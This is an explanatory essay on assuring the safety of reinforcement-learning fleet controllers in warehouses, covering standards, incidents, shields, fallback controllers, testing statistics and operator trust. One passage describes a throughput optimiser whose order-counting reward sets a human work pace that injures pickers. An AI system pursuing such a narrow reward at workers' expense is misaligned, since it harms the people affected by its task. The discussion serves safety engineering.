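A ten-line rule learned from data would have no place in a robot's stop function if nobody had tested it, even though anyone could read it. Its readability would make it easier to verify, but somebody would still have to do so and show what happens when a sensor fails. A large neural network that nobody can explain could be used to suggest priorities in a fenced area if it ran on a computer that could not affect the stop circuits.

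IEC 61508 also sets an order for reducing risk, starting with safe design, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. An explanation shown to an operator would presumably belong in the last group. It might still prevent harm, since people can make a safe system dangerous by misunderstanding it. TR 5469 describes a driver who cannot see why an automated car is going slowly, takes over, and only then encounters the black ice. An operator could make the same mistake by restarting a robot that its scanner has stopped.

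The EU's Omnibus lists a lack of transparency, along with unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Those requirements include a duty to give users enough information to understand the system and use it properly, and the Machinery Regulation will have to reflect that duty. Opacity may therefore become a legal problem for a learned safety component. But transparency is only one of several requirements, and even when users are well informed, a prediction that a robot will stop still has to be right in an emergency.

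These safety rules cannot explain why there are so few documented uses of RL in fleet control. The strictest provisions cover functions such as stopping for a person, which a network that only sets priorities does not perform. There is also little reason to use RL for stopping, because RL is useful when actions have delayed consequences that are hard to work out, and a robot should simply stop when something is too close. A network trained on labelled examples may well be useful for recognising people, but that is supervised learning and has a different safety case. Blaming the rules for keeping RL out of fleet control would require evidence that a regulator or certifier had rejected a priority-setting network even though the robots had a working stop circuit.

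### Cases that cross the line

Even when a separate circuit handles stopping, other functions can still put people at risk. For example, a bad priority order might cause a deadlock in a fenced area. The direct effect is only a delay to some totes, but a technician has to go onto the robot floor to clear it. If the gate's stop function fails once in every 1,000 entries, two entries a day lead to an average of 0.7 dangerous entries a year, and twenty a day lead to 7.3. The risk rises tenfold because of a controller that everyone considered non-critical, even though the gate is as reliable as before. This is the indirect effect that TR 5469 places at level C. The site can set a stricter target for the gate or limit entries, and developers can count deadlocks during testing. None of these measures requires knowing why the network preferred one order to another.

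A collision between robots can do harm even when nobody is near them. In July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, where robots drive on a grid above stacked boxes. Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. This account does not include the cause of the collision, so it is not evidence against learned control. It does show why a site's hazards have to be identified before its safety-critical functions are listed. IEC 61508 counts damage to property as harm. Where a crash could damage a battery and start a fire, the software that keeps robots apart may need the same treatment as a stop circuit. The MIT system's guarantee against collisions in simulation would not be enough, because real robots can skid or brake late.

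The load can also make a routine task hazardous. EHS Today describes a 2018 incident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for its load. A full explanation of the robot's movements would have added little, because someone needed to consider the danger of aerosol cans before the robot started handling them.

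The most difficult case is a throughput optimiser that sets the pace of human work. IBTimes UK reports on a 2025 study in *ILR Review* by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, which compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones, partly using records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, which include strains and repetitive-motion problems and can still put a worker on restricted duties. On these figures, total injuries were higher at the robotic sites unless severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones to begin with.

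The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. In online comments, warehouse staff described lighter physical work but higher targets, in some cases two or three times those at conventional sites, though nobody verified the comments independently. The comparison cannot show that any particular robot caused an injury, and the researchers do not attribute the difference to RL. The records are also old. Amazon says its worldwide rate of recordable incidents fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, but that figure combines robotic and conventional sites.

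Even so, the study shows how a warehouse could harm people without any safety function failing. A scanner can prevent a robot from hitting a picker, but it doesn't detect when the picker has lifted too many boxes. If the reward counts only completed orders, even a policy that works perfectly may bring totes as fast as people can bear. The Omnibus defines a safety component by its purpose and the consequences of its failure, so an optimiser that injures people while working correctly could fall outside the definition. Explaining individual decisions wouldn't help much, because each delivery would be justified on its own. Publishing the reward and limiting the rate of work the optimiser can set would be more useful.

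The AI Act's employment category may cover such a system even where product safety law does not. The category includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or monitor their performance. A controller that directs human pickers, as in the simulations by Krnjaic and colleagues, could fall into it by giving faster pickers more work. The system would then be legally high-risk even if every robot had a certified scanner. High-risk duties in employment apply from December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

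## Showing that a controller is safe without explaining it

Engineers can make a system safe even when they can't explain or verify one of its parts. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but a pump that limits the dose is safe however often the patient presses the button.

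Sha's other example is a sorting program. A fast, unverified program rearranges a list, and the surrounding software lets it move items but not add, change or delete them. A short verified program then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and nobody has to understand the fast program.

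This idea can arguably be extended to learned policies, making explanations unnecessary. Containment limits what a policy can do, formal verification proves that it meets a stated requirement, and a track record shows how often it has failed. None of this requires knowing why the policy prefers one action to another. Containment can also be more reliable than an explanation, which may be wrong without anyone noticing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes containment as separating capability from authority, so that the learned controller proposes actions and a separate mechanism allows or blocks them.

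### Shielding

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before a robot carries them out. Early shields blocked every action that might ever lead to harm, however unlikely, which in a busy warehouse could rule out most of what a robot does. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a version that tolerates small risks. It works roughly like this:

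1. Engineers build a model of the environment. It contains the states that matter for safety, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, and the probability of each next state. It leaves out everything else, such as which packages are still on the shelves.
2. They mark the unsafe states, for example two vehicles meeting in a narrow aisle.
3. For each action in each state, software computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, called the horizon.
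4. The shield removes the actions whose risk is above a threshold. If every action is too risky, it leaves only the safest.
5. The policy chooses among the remaining actions.

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, over a horizon of $h$ steps, as

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\cdot\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

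where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The last term is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps.

Suppose a robot at a junction can wait, turn or drive on. If it drives on, there is a 4% chance that a cart comes out of the cross-aisle, and in half of those cases even the hardest braking would not prevent a collision. The risk of driving on is therefore 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. If waiting has a risk of 0.1% and turning 0.4%, a risk threshold of 1% rules out driving on. The policy then picks whichever of the other two has the higher action value, and the risk stays below 1% whatever the reason for its choice.

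Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in a simulated warehouse where a forklift carries packages to an exit while other forklifts move around it. They modelled the other forklifts' movements by counting which way they turned in small practice layouts, and set the shield's horizon to 10 steps. The forklift completed its deliveries in 16% of training episodes without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with eight crossings shielded. An episode ended when the forklift had delivered everything or collided, so even with eight crossings shielded it apparently crashed in 29% of episodes.

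### What a shield assumes

A shield's guarantee applies only to the model of the environment, which may differ from the real warehouse. Jansen and colleagues kept the horizon short partly because errors in a learned model accumulate over longer ones. But a short horizon misses dangers that take longer to develop. In their tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, a 10-step shield could not stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player, and the shielded player never won on the largest maze.

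The risk calculation also assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the current step, but the learned policy may instead take one small permitted risk after another. If each of 100 independent decisions carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. As *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such shields ignore the risk a robot has already taken because tracking it would make the computation harder.

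*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with a perfect model, no shield can both guarantee a limit on the overall risk and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a robot is sent at random into one of two aisles with equal probability, each aisle has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the site accepts a 50% chance of crashing, an unrealistic limit that keeps the arithmetic simple. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one aisle is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. A safe shield can therefore allow the shortcut in at most one aisle, and it will interfere with any acceptable policy that uses the shortcut in the other.

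Some newer shields limit the overall risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one that works throughout training, as long as engineers know the true probabilities of the safety-relevant events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for estimated probabilities and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated level of confidence.

All of these shields depend on sensors. If a scanner misses the technician kneeling by the shelf, the shield correctly calculates the risk, but for an empty aisle. Learned safety filters have the same weakness. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) reports trials on real robots with a filter that is a neural network trained on sensor data. The robots kept a minimum safe distance in "nearly all" scenarios, which may be good enough for smooth traffic but not for a safety function.

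Fleets add a further difficulty because some rules concern several robots at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated warehouse where an empty robot must not block a loaded one in a queue. This rule depends on how both robots move, so ordinary shields that each handle one robot can't enforce it. Robots may also lose contact with each other. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) combines learned coordination with a filter that corrects unsafe commands, and reports safe operation in its tests, which were all simulated.

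### Fallback controllers

Another form of containment hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one nears an unsafe state. This design, called the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance controller that doesn't need to be verified, a verified fallback, and a decision module that switches between them.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. A robot driving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch must happen at least 2.2 metres from an obstacle. If a wet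 floor halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and switching at 2.2 metres is no longer safe.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

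Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied the idea to a mobile robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They trained one RL controller, then a second whose training they stopped early so that it could stand in for a bad controller. The fallback was pure pursuit, which steers towards a point a little way ahead on the path, with its speed capped at 0.5 metres per second. The table gives results from 30 simulated runs per controller on a track with sharp corners. Regulated pure pursuit is a standard conventional controller that slows down for bends and obstacles.

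| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| RL with fallback | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained RL | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained RL with fallback | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 | 0.949 |

The fallback kept even the undertrained controller within the limit. But on this track, the RL controller with the fallback was hardly faster than the fallback alone. Regulated pure pursuit met the same limit at nearly twice the speed. Once the fallback took over, it kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, which removed most of the benefit of learning.

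The results also show that a guarantee can depend on the cases used to derive it. To find out when to switch, Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths each, for a total of nearly 1.2 million runs. They concluded that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres. It strayed further with both RL controllers, because the random paths did not include corners as sharp as those on the track. The robot still stayed within the 1-metre limit, but it would have exceeded a limit of 0.7 metres.

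Sha writes that engineers of such a system must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) specifies the timing condition further. The fallback and the decision module must run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one ends the guarantee. This is a good reason to put a robot's stop function on separate hardware.

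In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further by doing without a verified fallback. Their system checks commands at runtime and uses no information about the inside of either controller. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks provably prevented collisions even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a controller nobody can explain cannot be part of a safe system.

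### Formal verification

Formal verification of a policy means proving that it meets a requirement in every state within a defined range, whereas a test checks one state at a time. For example, engineers might try to prove that a network always commands zero speed when the input shows an object within a metre and a half. If the proof fails, the software may produce a counterexample, a state in which the policy breaks the requirement. Neither a proof nor a counterexample explains why the policy acts as it does.

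Mehmood and colleagues note that neural network controllers are hard to verify before use. A short decision tree is usually easier to verify. For networks, engineers can verify something smaller. Jansen and colleagues applied formal verification to the model of the environment but not to the learned controller. This made the problem manageable, since the safety model of one Pac-Man maze had about 10<sup>12</sup> states, compared with 10<sup>50</sup> for the full game. The repair routine in the MIT and Symbotic system also lets engineers avoid verifying the network.

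Someone also has to write down the requirement, and there is no known correct priority order to base it on. A requirement that no robot waits longer than ten minutes would be useful, but proving that the controller meets it would require a model of the whole fleet's traffic. A proof about how a network responds to its inputs also doesn't show whether the sensors report the right inputs.

### How much testing is enough?

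A long record without accidents seems to be the simplest evidence of all. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard formula for the probability of getting through a period without one. For $n$ hours it is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

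$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would have been less than 5%.

To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a fleet needs about 3 million robot-hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day reaches that total in 150 days. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 days. One in a million is the least demanding rate in performance level d, and supporting a rate ten times lower would take the same fleet just over four years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, concludes that for some systems the required reliability is too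 high to establish by failure-free operation alone.

The figure of 150 days is optimistic because not every robot-hour provides new evidence. An hour in which nobody comes near a robot doesn't test whether it stops for people. For a stop function, testers should count the occasions on which it had to act and use that count as $n$ in the same formula.

The robots also run the same software, so a fault in one copy is in all of them. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, such faults are the main concern in nuclear plants when engineers consider how several controls might fail together. A thousand robots in one building may spend 150 days under much the same conditions and never encounter a condition that triggers the fault. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) develop statistics for dependent tests,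 where one failure may make the next more likely.

The right unit of evidence for a fleet controller is hours of operation, not robot-hours, because one controller plans for the whole building. Running it for 150 days at 20 hours a day gives 3,000 hours of evidence, not 3 million, so the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000 hours.

A new version of the policy weakens the evidence further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. Retraining to correct one behaviour may alter others. If a company retrains every 30 days, each version runs for at most 600,000 robot-hours on those 1,000 robots, and the bound never falls below 5 failures per million hours. A new layout also weakens the evidence, even if the software stays the same. Moving a row of shelves can create a blind corner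 that robots pass hundreds of times a day, and the old record contains no hours at that corner.

Developers can test less if they already have good grounds for confidence that a controller is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a statistical method that combines earlier confidence with test results and could reduce the testing for autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. The earlier confidence must have a basis, such as design reviews or formal proofs. An explanation might contribute, for example by showing that retraining had changed only how robots choose charging stations, but assessors would need a reason to believe it.

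Failures need to be counted separately from performance, because a controller can perform well and still fail regularly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent on a grid with slippery ground and lava. Without a shield, the agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A warehouse could likewise have excellent throughput and a steady number of near misses.

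### Where explanations still help

Containment has an important advantage over testing because a shield or fallback works with any policy, including a retrained one. It does not require an explanation of the policy. But people still have to choose the hazards, the model and the thresholds, and they can leave something out. An explanation of odd behaviour might reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

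Containment can make a robot safe but not useful, for example by preventing it from moving at all. If a shield blocks so many actions that traffic stops, developers need to find out whether the policy, the model or the threshold is causing the problem. Operators need to know when a block is protecting someone, which requires an explanation of the shield more than of the policy.

Rieder and colleagues offer one. A shield is usually a huge table that lists the permitted actions for every state, which is nearly as hard to read as a network. They turn it into a hierarchy of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions:

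- The first tree sorts states into four groups. In a safe state every action is allowed, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state every action exceeds the threshold, and in an unsafe state the violation has already happened.
- A second tree covers the group of similar states that the current one belongs to, and shows which actions the shield allows and under what conditions.
- If someone asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows the most likely ways it would end badly even if the controller acted as safely as possible afterwards.

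In one example, a car is 4 metres behind an object. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away at the next step and could no longer avoid a collision by braking.

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a grid of slippery ice with holes, a highway simulator and a model of an aircraft steering along a taxiway. They measured each tree's size by counting its nodes, which are its questions and final answers. For comparison, the table includes a single tree that represents the whole shield.

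| Test | Entries in the shield | Single tree | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

In the largest case, the first tree is about 4,000 times smaller than the shield, though the appendix lists it at slightly under 70 nodes instead of 57. With fixed speeds, the hierarchy adds little because a single tree is already short. The small sizes also depend on questions the researchers wrote themselves, such as how much room would remain if the car accelerated. They say another question would shrink the largest tree drastically but would require more detailed knowledge of the problem. For a warehouse, somebody would need to write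 equivalent questions about aisles, loads and junctions.

In the largest case, the second trees took less than 3.6 seconds each on a laptop, fast enough for an operator with forty seconds to spare. The first tree matches the shield's classification of every state exactly, so it shows operators correctly what the shield does. They can still be misled about the real risk if the shield's model of the world is inaccurate. In the largest highway test, the shield was supposed to allow no risk of a collision, but the car crashed a few times during training because the model was not fully accurate.

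Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work. A 57-node tree is certainly easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries, but nobody has tested whether an operator could use it under pressure. The trees also do not explain the policy itself. At the junction, they could show that driving on is blocked because a person is too close, but not why the network ranked the robot low.

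### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe. It starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence. A warehouse's safety case might include the claims that the stop circuit works, that the scanners detect people throughout the building, and that the fleet controller cannot override either. Explanations can be part of the evidence for some claims, but not every claim needs them.

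The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching case about a hypothetical future trial. An RL policy trained in simulation recommends turns and altitude changes to keep aircraft apart. A human air traffic controller approves, changes or rejects each recommendation and gives all instructions to pilots. The network has only about 8,320 parameters, but a supervisor still cannot see why it recommends a particular turn.

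The main claim is that the policy's behaviour is explainable enough for the trial's supervisors and the system's developers and regulators. A full safety case would also need other claims, because a recommendation can be easy to explain and still bring two aircraft too close together. The suggested arguments for explainability go beyond the explanations themselves. They include an analysis of what the reward has taught the policy to favour, tests of whether explanations overload the human controller, monitoring for traffic unlike the training data, and rules about who can halt the trial.

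The hardest question in the teaching case, left for discussion, is whether a policy that performs well should count as safe if its developers can't fully explain its recommendations. According to the case, a mistaken reward could make the policy consistently wrong in ways that would be hard to detect from explanations alone. Live radar data may also arrive late or incomplete without any obvious sign. An explanation would then describe a sensible response to traffic that is no longer there.

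Explanations matter more here than they do for a robot's stop function because the human controller has to keep bad recommendations from being carried out. A person who must approve each turn needs some way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, whereas a stop circuit can cut the power without making that judgment. A warehouse that relied on operators to catch dangerous commands from its fleet controller would need explanations for the same reason, but installing a stop circuit would be safer.

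## Trust as reliance that matches reliability

When every robot has a working stop circuit, the main result of an operator misjudging the fleet controller is lost time. Better explanations are supposed to prevent such mistakes by earning the operator's trust. But "trust" can mean a feeling about the controller or a decision to leave it alone, and increasing one may not increase the other.

### Trust, reliance and related terms

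Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude. People have it when they expect a machine or person to help them reach their goals, the outcome is uncertain, and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the controller's decision in place. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can trust the controller, intend to leave it alone, and still intervene because a manager is demanding an urgent tote.

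Several related terms are easy to confuse with these:

- **Trustworthiness** is a property of the controller: how well it does what people need from it, whatever they think of it.
- **Acceptance** is willingness to adopt a system at all. A site manager can accept a controller that the night shift distrusts.
- **Compliance** is responding to a signal that something is wrong. An operator who walks over because an alert reports a deadlock is complying, while one who stays away because the screen shows normal running is relying. Lee and See cite experiments by Meyer in which people were more cautious with warnings than with signals that all was well.

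According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. This counts against the claim that operators cannot trust a controller that nobody can explain. Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). An explanation of a policy mainly provides information about process. In one experiment they describe, a written statement of the automation's purpose was enough to give operators high trust in its purpose from the start. Explanations may still make trust more robust, because trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

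### Misuse and disuse

Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, call overreliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

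Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of deadlocks but also flags 2% of ordinary stops as deadlocks. If 50 of every 10,000 stops are deadlocks, it raises about 50 true alarms and 199 false ones. Although the detector seems very accurate, about four in five of its alarms are false, so operators will probably start ignoring it.

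They also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for the people who have to work with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator who relies too much or too little on a controller is not necessarily at fault.

### A worked example

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. They also want trust to be *specific*, meaning it differs between functions and changes with the situation. An invented example shows why calibration alone isn't enough.

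Suppose a fleet controller makes the right decision in 95% of ordinary cases but only 60% of cases with a blocked aisle. An operator is right in 85% of both, and blocked aisles make up 10% of cases. The share of right outcomes is

$$A=\sum_k w_k\left[a_k c_k+(1-a_k)h_k\right]$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases of kind $k$, $c_k$ and $h_k$ are the controller's and the operator's chances of being right, and $a_k$ is the share of those cases in which the operator accepts the controller's decision. This gives:

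- always accepting: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%
- always overriding: 85%
- overriding only at blocked aisles: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 94%

An operator who knows that the controller is right 91.5% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in it overall. Since 91.5% is better than 85%, that operator will always accept, and will miss the last 2.5 percentage points. To gain them, the operator has to know that blocked aisles are different and recognise them when they occur.

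An explanation can therefore improve on blanket acceptance only if it helps the operator tell which decisions to accept and which to override. "Waiting to improve traffic flow" wouldn't help, because it would be true in both kinds of case. "Rerouted because aisle 14 is blocked" would help an operator in a control room who can't see the fallen carton. Reassurance could raise someone who overrides everything from 85% to 91.5%, but no higher, and a notice giving the controller's record might do the same.

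A warning about blocked aisles can also do harm if it goes off too often. Let $t$ be the share of blocked-aisle cases in which an explanation leads the operator to override, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases in which it does so by mistake. If the overrides fall at random within each kind of case, the gain over always accepting is

$$0.1\times(0.85-0.60)\,t-0.9\times(0.95-0.85)\,f=0.025\,t-0.09\,f$$

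With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, the result is 93.3%. If $f$ rises to 30%, the result falls to about 91%, slightly worse than having no explanation and always accepting. Ordinary cases are so common that needless overrides quickly cancel the gain.

The best rule can also go out of date. If retraining raised the controller's accuracy at blocked aisles from 60% to 90%, always accepting would give 94.5%, and overriding there would lower that by half a point. But an operator who always takes over at blocked aisles may never learn this. Lee and See point out that people can't observe automation that carries out actions unless they let it act, which may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a system improves.

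The example assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that overriding takes no time or effort. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) describes the choice as a comparison between the values of the automation and the manual alternative, and lists misjudging these values as a cause of both misuse and disuse. If each override took an operator several minutes, accepting some of the controller's poorer decisions might be better.

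### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers cannot directly observe an attitude such as trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the measures into questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. Questionnaires can ask about the system's ability, the person's general tendency to trust, or trust itself. Behavioural measures include how often people take manual control and how often they accept advice. Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers often report one number for "trust" when they have measured only one part of it.

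Operators rely on the controller appropriately when they accept its decisions where it is more reliable than they are and override it where it is not. A single number is rarely enough to measure this. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, uses two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The table applies them to 1,000 decisions from the example, of which the controller gets 915 right and 85 wrong.

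| Operator's habit | Takeovers | Correct decisions accepted | Wrong decisions overridden | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 | 100% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Always overrides | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 100 | 90% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Overrides at blocked aisles | 100 | 93% | 47% | 94% |

The last two operators take over equally often, so a count of takeovers can't distinguish the one who understands the controller from the one who intervenes at random, but the two rates can. Even the best operator in the table catches fewer than half the wrong decisions, because 45 of the 85 are in ordinary cases that the operator has no reason to suspect.

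*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. The field usually defines reliance as appropriate when people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the operator who overrides at blocked aisles under-relies in the 60 cases where the controller was right, although someone who knows only whether an aisle is blocked has no better rule. If the controller's and the operator's mistakes were independent, an operator who could spot every mistake would reach 98.7%, so there is a lot to gain from explanations that expose individual errors.

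About half of the experiments use two measures that require people to decide before they see the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice. The measures would be awkward to use in a warehouse, where the robot has usually stopped before the operator has formed an opinion. The experiments also differ from warehouse work in that 20 of the 22 used novices and seven used a simulated AI system.

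People's answers to trust questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Participants' reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers wrote of a "trust reliance paradox". Other studies have found that the two match closely.

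Operators' questionnaire answers can differ from their behavior for ordinary reasons. Operators may trust the controller less than their answers suggest, or trust it more than their takeovers suggest but have even more confidence in themselves. A tired operator may leave a doubtful decision alone because checking it is too much work. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can make the same choice while holding very different views of the system, and that many questionnaires mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. An overall rating also hides which decisions an operator trusts. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much research still relies on one such rating, whereas calibration is a relation between trust and performance. An operator who always accepts the controller's decisions and one who overrides it at blocked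 aisles might both rate it six out of seven.

Personality questionnaires can also mislead. Lee and See describe an experiment where people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed only 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, though they say this needs further study. A warehouse that used such a scale to screen out "complacent" operators could lose the people who are best at noticing failures.

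Trust also changes with a delay, declining over time after a fault and then recovering gradually. Lee and See report that an equation including this lag accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in operators' patterns of reliance in earlier work by Lee and Moray. A questionnaire given the day after a bad jam may therefore reflect the jam more than the controller's usual performance.

### Objections to calibration

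The worked example depends on somebody knowing which decisions were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that research on calibrated trust usually assumes this, along with a stable standard of comparison and a fixed set of goals and options. They accept the approach for well-defined decisions but argue that researchers have extended it to medicine, law and other fields where these conditions often fail. Their argument is conceptual and uses the example of a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path and is injured on it.

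The objection has some force in a warehouse. There is a definite answer to whether a robot is deadlocked or its scanner has detected a person, but not to whether a priority order is right, so a figure such as "95% right" would have to come from rerunning the traffic in a simulator and comparing the results. The operator's goals may also differ from those the network was trained on. In the MIT and Symbotic system, the network's reward ignores deadlines, so an operator who lets an urgent tote through is wrong by that measure but may be right under the customer's contract. Better-calibrated trust would not settle whether the reward or the contract should count.

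One reply is to make the theory more exact by assigning a value to every outcome and computing the best possible reliance. Benk and Sokol argue that this works only once people have agreed on what the problem is. For a fleet, that suggests agreeing on deadlines and throughput targets before measuring whether operators rely on the controller correctly.

Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that the calibration approach assumes one person supervising a highly capable machine, and treats problems of trust mainly as a matter of supplying the right information at the right time. They want designers to also consider *responsivity*, which is how usefully the machine responds to people's needs in different situations. An operator who keeps reporting a blocked aisle and sees robots still heading into it may lose trust for good reason, and a clearer account of the routing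 wouldn't fix that. Their criteria for responsivity are preliminary, and they had not yet tested them with human participants, whereas the reliance calculation can be checked where the right answer is known.

### Reliance without a choice

Parasuraman and Riley define the use of automation as voluntary. That definition fits an operator who has time to think and a button to press, but many people in a warehouse have neither.

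Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to understand a routing decision, but the software replans every five. The plan will have changed several times before the operator can judge it. The logs will record that the operator accepted every decision, but this may not reflect trust, because Lee and See point out that a shortage of time can break the link between trust and behaviour. Outcomes will be right 91.5% of the time whether the operator trusts the controller, distrusts it or is absent. If the operator could step in on time at half the blocked aisles, the figure would rise to 92.75%. Explaining each decision would not improve outcomes at the other blocked aisles.

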